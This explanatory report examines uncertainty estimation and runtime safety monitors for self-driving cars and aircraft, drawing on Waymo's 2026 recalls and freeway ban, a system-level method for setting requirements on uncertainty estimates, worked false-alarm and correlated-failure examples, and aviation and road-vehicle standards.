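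Smith raises a similar objection to the industry's definition of a safe stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as this condition. A level 4 system must reach it without a person's help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

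The penalty for stopping also depends on what other cars do. The earlier decision example fixed it at 3 units, which might be fair for one car on an otherwise clear street. If ten cars stop at the same intersection, they can block it, and the total penalty may be far more than 30 units. A car whose penalty covers only its own delay will then stop too readily.

Crash statistics leave out most of this harm. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't include harm to a patient who waits an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance.

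San Francisco wants state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The city has the stronger case, because the changes Waymo described deal mainly with power cuts, and a larger fleet could cause a larger blockage in some other emergency.

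### Cars that drove into closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on freeways, where they repeatedly drove on when they should have slowed down or stayed out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

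Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars running the same software can misread the same scene in the same way, so engineers should not treat the 13 entries as independent failures. If there was enough time between the cars, an alert after the first entry could have kept the others away.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority than other hazards. The update also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

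The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Rivers adds that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

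From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company still planned to continue testing with a trained specialist in the car.

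Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, after eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a software update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more incidents followed on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It had no final remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways.

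The second recall concerned a fault that Rivers describes as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

The published account does not establish whether the car stopped following the instruction because it could no longer detect the officer. If that was the cause, the car's software should have kept using information it already had, as should Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

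### What is known about the cars' own uncertainty

The cars' requests during the blackout show that the system treated some dark signals as doubtful. Waymo says the cars are designed to handle "this uncertainty cautiously", but it does not explain what triggers a request. The software might calculate its confidence and compare it with a threshold, as KnowNo does, or it might follow a fixed rule that certain dark intersections need confirmation.

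The freeway evidence is harder to interpret. NHTSA's report on the construction-zone recall attributes the Bay Area entries to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better uncertainty estimate would not help equally with these two faults.

A car that failed to recognise a construction zone may have estimated with high confidence that the lane was open. In that case, it needed a better way to detect closures or a monitor that used other information, such as a list of planned roadworks. Alternatively, it may have estimated some uncertainty, but too little to change its behaviour. A lower uncertainty threshold for slowing down might then have been enough.

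If the car recognised the zone but prioritised avoiding another hazard, the fault was in how it weighed the risks, and even a perfect estimate of whether the lane was closed would not have corrected it.

The update slowed cars when they might be in a construction zone, so the new software could respond to an uncertain detection. We can't tell from the update whether the earlier software also detected possible construction zones but did not respond to them. None of the published accounts includes the cars' confidence before they entered the lanes, or whether any of them requested help first.

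A separate recall over flooded roads is a clearer example of a weak response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the lane might be impassable and slowed down, but did not stop. Since it had detected the hazard, the failure was at least partly in its response.

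More frequent requests for help would not solve the freeway problem on their own, because a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres during a 30-second wait for an answer. The car would first have to slow down or stay out of the doubtful lane, then use the remote assistant to decide what to do next. A lower threshold for requesting help could also recreate the December backlog if a large closure affected many cars at once.

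The Department of Motor Vehicles will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A new software update alone would be weak evidence, since Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 more times after the June update. Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

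## Testing whether the monitor can be trusted

An uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated and still not make a car safer. Suppose a network mispredicts other drivers' paths 10% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but the planner receives the same number in every situation and cannot use it to identify the riskier ones. A badly calibrated estimate may be good enough if the planner always leaves plenty of room. Engineers therefore have to test the estimate together with the software that acts on it.

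### From a system requirement to a requirement on the estimate

Safety engineers usually work from the whole system down to its parts. As Hodge and colleagues describe, they ask how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and then give that component its own safety requirement. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, do this for uncertainty estimates. They start from a requirement on the system:

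P(C > c) < α

Here C is a cost that measures how badly the system behaved, c is the highest acceptable cost, and α is how often the system may exceed it. They then break the probability down by the type of situation, z, and by the combination of uncertainty and error, l:

Σ P(C > c | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z) < α

The first factor describes how well the planner copes with each combination, and the last is how often each type of situation occurs. Engineers estimate both from data. The inequality then limits the middle factor, which describes how well the uncertainty estimate tracks the errors. This limit is the requirement on the uncertainty estimate.

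Here is an example with invented numbers and one type of situation. A car may behave unacceptably at most 1% of the time, and its path predictions are wrong 10% of the time. The planner behaves unacceptably in 0.1% of cases when the prediction is right, in 2% when it is wrong and the estimate flags it, and in 20% when it is wrong and unflagged. If q is the share of wrong predictions that the estimate fails to flag, the requirement is

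0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × (20% × q + 2% × (1 − q)) < 1%

so q has to be below 39%, and the estimate must flag at least 61% of the wrong predictions.

A more careful planner might behave unacceptably in only 8% of the unflagged cases. The total would then be at most 0.89%, so the car would meet the requirement even if the estimate flagged nothing. But if the original car moved to a busier city where 20% of its predictions were wrong, the estimate would have to flag about 86% of those wrong predictions.

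The requirement's weak point is its dataset. Situations missing from the dataset have zero weight in the sum, so the requirement does not cover unforeseen conditions.

### A planner that ignored confident forecasts

Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to driving software, using 12,452 data points from recordings made in Boston and Singapore. One module forecasts the path of the nearest road user, and a planner and controller use the forecast to choose the car's path. For each forecast, they gave the planner a series of uncertainty values from 0 to 1 to see how it reacted.

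One planner puts more weight on avoiding collisions as uncertainty rises. A higher weight made it safer by keeping it further from others, but it did worse on a broader measure that also counts progress, lane position and control effort.

A second planner is meant to trust the forecast less when uncertainty is high and concentrate on staying in its lane. It generally did best at a middling uncertainty of about 0.5 and worse at both ends. The formula explains why. It multiplies the weight on avoiding collisions and making progress by σ, the uncertainty, and the weight on lane-keeping by 1 / (1 − σ). The ratio between the two is

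σ × (1 − σ)

which is 0 when σ is 0, rises to 0.25 when σ is 0.5, and falls back towards 0 as σ approaches 1. When the forecast is certain, this planner ignores it completely. Better calibration would not help, because the fault is in how the planner uses the number.

Deglurkar and colleagues also compared complete designs using two measures of uncertainty: the spread around the most likely path, and the doubt about which of several paths the road user will take. The table shows average costs (lower is better), multiplied by 100, relative to a system that knew the road user's actual path.

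| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Avoids others | Spread around likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Avoids others | Doubt between paths | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Keeps to its lane | Spread around likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Keeps to its lane | Doubt between paths | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Neither uncertainty measure is better in every respect. For the avoiding planner, measuring doubt between paths gave the best safety result in the table and the worst overall driving. The lane-keeping planner beat the plain planner on overall driving with either measure, but had by far the worst safety results. A team that tuned its software on the overall score alone could have chosen the lane-keeping planner without noticing its poor safety.

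These tests were open-loop, so the car's choices did not affect what happened next. On a real road, a car that hesitates changes what other drivers do. Deglurkar and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Spotting vehicles on a runway

The second system warns the pilot of a landing aircraft about vehicles on the runway. A neural network searches each camera image for objects and gives every detection a confidence score. A tracker then combines the detections over time into a probability that each detected object exists.

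The simplest tracker uses only the latest confidence score. The "regression" and "histogram" trackers use the average and variance of recent scores, and earlier data on how such scores behave. All three produced more bad probabilities as the network's calibration got worse, but the simplest tracker deteriorated fastest. A better tracker can therefore make up for some of the network's miscalibration.

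They also tested a tracker that ignores the scores and checks only whether detections keep arriving. The last two columns show the share of brightness changes under which each tracker stayed within a set limit.

| Tracker | Miss rate | False positive rate | Robust on misses | Robust on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores scores | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% | 80% |
| Latest score | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% | 0% |
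| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% | 56% |
| Histogram | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% | 17% |

The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer objects than the tracker that ignored the scores, but it had about 65% more false positives. When the images became brighter or darker, the tracker that ignored the scores had the fewest misses and the fewest false positives. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that the altered images made the network miss real objects or report false ones, and that even a tracker that uses uncertainty can do little to correct these errors.

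The evidence is thin, since it comes from 12 landing scenarios. The 0% is also strange, because that tracker's false positive rate at normal brightness was well within the limit of 11%. The method counts a brightness level only if there is 90% confidence that the tracker meets the limit, and 11 sampled levels may have been too few to reach that confidence for any of them.

### Most alarms about rare hazards are false

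Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 contains a hazard. A monitor catches 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. Its balanced accuracy, the measure used for several of the robot monitors, is an excellent 97%. In a million frames, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No hazard | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

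Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real. Catching every hazard would raise this share only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one frame in 10,500. The taxiing monitor flagged a fifth of safe moments in its worst test, so it would do far worse if violations were this rare.

An alarm still raises the chance of a hazard from 0.01% to 0.94%, and silence lowers it to 0.0005%. If every ignored hazard led to a collision, the costs in the earlier decision example would favour stopping at any probability above 0.5%, so the car should stop at every alarm. At ten frames a second, there would be about 360 false alarms an hour. The cost of 3 units per stop was meant for occasional stops and would be much too low for stops this frequent.

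A response that does little harm if the alarm is false suits such a monitor better. The car could reduce throttle or point another sensor at the spot, and brake hard only if a second source confirms the alarm. Engineers also have to report the false alarm rate per hour of ordinary driving, because a test set in which half of the runs fail makes the alarms look far more reliable than they will be on the road.

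### Combining evidence over time

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the frames were independent, the monitor would still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of hazards that stay in view, its false alarm rate would fall to one in a million, and about 99% of its alarms would be real.

Successive frames are not independent, though. Suppose half of the false alarms come from random noise and half from things that persist, such as a shadow or a smear on the lens. Waiting for three frames removes nearly all the false alarms from noise but none of the persistent ones, so the false alarm rate falls only from 1% to about 0.5%. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. The wait also takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 6 metres.

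Counting alarms by frame exaggerates the number of interruptions. If one shadow triggers alarms in 30 consecutive frames, the car has to respond only once. But a real hazard also spans many frames, so counting events instead does not necessarily improve the share of alarms that are real.

The runway trackers have the same problem. They use a sequential test, which multiplies the evidence from successive images until it is strong enough to support a decision. The simplest tracker treats a confidence of 0.7 as odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Starting from even odds, five such images give 2.33⁵, or 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. But if one patch of glare caused all five scores, they provide little more evidence than a single image, and the probability should have stayed near 70%.

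On the German traffic sign data, a vote over ten images still had an error rate of 3.7%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been below 0.1%.

Combining frames therefore corrects errors that change from frame to frame. For errors that persist, the system needs evidence that may not contain the same errors, such as a view from another angle or a reading from another kind of sensor.

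### Billions of failure-free hours

Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard for commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5%, as in the earlier zero-error bound, gives

T = 3 / λ

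so supporting a rate of one in a billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. Waymo's 4,488 cars, all driving day and night, would need 76 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The test hours also have to come from the same software and conditions as later use. After an update, the old hours count only as far as engineers can argue that the change did not matter, and a billion hours in sunshine would be little evidence of performance in snow. Simulation is faster, but someone has to show that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

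Testing a monitor on hazards alone needs far less data. If it catches 59 out of 59 independent hazards, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. Catching 3,000 out of 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%. The hazards must resemble those on the road in kind and proportion. They must also be separate events, because 59 frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one test than to 59.

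### When the monitor and the main system fail together

Multiplying two modest failure rates seems to avoid the need for billions of hours of testing. If the main system fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000, the product is one undetected failure in a billion hours.

The multiplication is valid only if the second figure is the monitor's miss rate on the main system's own failures:

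P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(monitor misses | main fails)

To support that figure, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 such failures without a miss. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, the same as before. Engineers can create failures artificially, for example by blurring images, but this only tests the monitor on the kinds of failure they thought of.

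Using the monitor's average miss rate instead can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 1% of driving is into low sun. The main system fails in 10% of those situations and in 0.01% of the rest. The monitor would miss a failure 80% of the time in low sun and 1% of the time otherwise.

| | Low sun | Other conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system fails | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Monitor misses a failure | 80% | 1% | 1.8% |
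| Both | 8% | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

Multiplying the two averages gives one double failure in about 51,000 situations. The true rate is about one in 1,250, roughly 40 times as high. The monitor misses 73% of failures because most of them occur in situations where it is weakest.

In general,

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(monitor misses) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both. It is likely to be positive for a monitor that reads the same camera, uses the same network's features or learned from the same data. It could be negative for a radar check that works best when the sun blinds the camera. Without evidence about the covariance, engineers can safely claim only that both fail together no more often than the main system fails alone, which gives the monitor no credit at all.

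A good monitor therefore does not justify a weak main system. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see run-time assurance in general as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. They add that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model no longer holds if the real system deviates significantly from that model.

### What standards and regulators ask for

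A standard can contain strict requirements and still be voluntary. Its requirements bind a company that claims to follow it, or whose regulator or customer insists on it. Many of the existing documents on run-time uncertainty are guidance or drafts, which are weaker than a standard.

For road vehicles, the main standard on hazards that arise without a broken part is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448. It covers gaps in the specification and insufficient performance, and describes itself as an argument framework and guidance. One clause covers the operation phase, including what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve safety issues. Observing a fleet is different from having each car estimate its own uncertainty, although those estimates could be useful data for it. The first edition is still the published one, and its successor, ISO's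 *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was a working draft in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and includes measures to take during operation. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, is stricter about evidence from use because it requires safety performance indicators, but a company could choose indicators that do not involve the car's own uncertainty.

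ASTM F3269 is the closest thing aviation has to a design pattern. Its 2021 edition describes how to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions with run-time assurance, using a monitor and backup like those in the Simplex architecture. It is a standard practice that a manufacturer can propose to a regulator, not a law.

The most explicit text on uncertainty comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA lists objectives for a company seeking approval. The system should be able to:

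- indicate the level of confidence in its output, from measurements or from a calculation of uncertainty
- monitor whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- monitor whether its confidence stays within the specified level
- record the results of this monitoring.

The objectives specify no numerical level of confidence, and a network that is confident but wrong would pass the fourth objective. The second could catch some of these errors, because an out-of-distribution detector can flag an unfamiliar image even when the network is confident about it.

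The last objective would help after an accident. EASA wants the records to support day-to-day safety monitoring, the designer's continuing assessment and official investigations. Similar records from Waymo's cars would show whether their software registered any uncertainty it could have acted on before the cars entered closed lanes.

All of these objectives use the word "should", and EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The paper also covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal adds advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent, which is the category closest to a driverless car.

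Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

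EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities suggests questions for regulators to ask, including how a company will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA (2026) offers the questions as a starting point for early discussions and does not propose that other countries copy its rules.

None of this settles how good an uncertainty estimate has to be. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into evidence about its machine-learning part. Deglurkar and colleagues' inequality is one way to do part of this, but a company using it would still have to justify its figures for how often each situation occurs.
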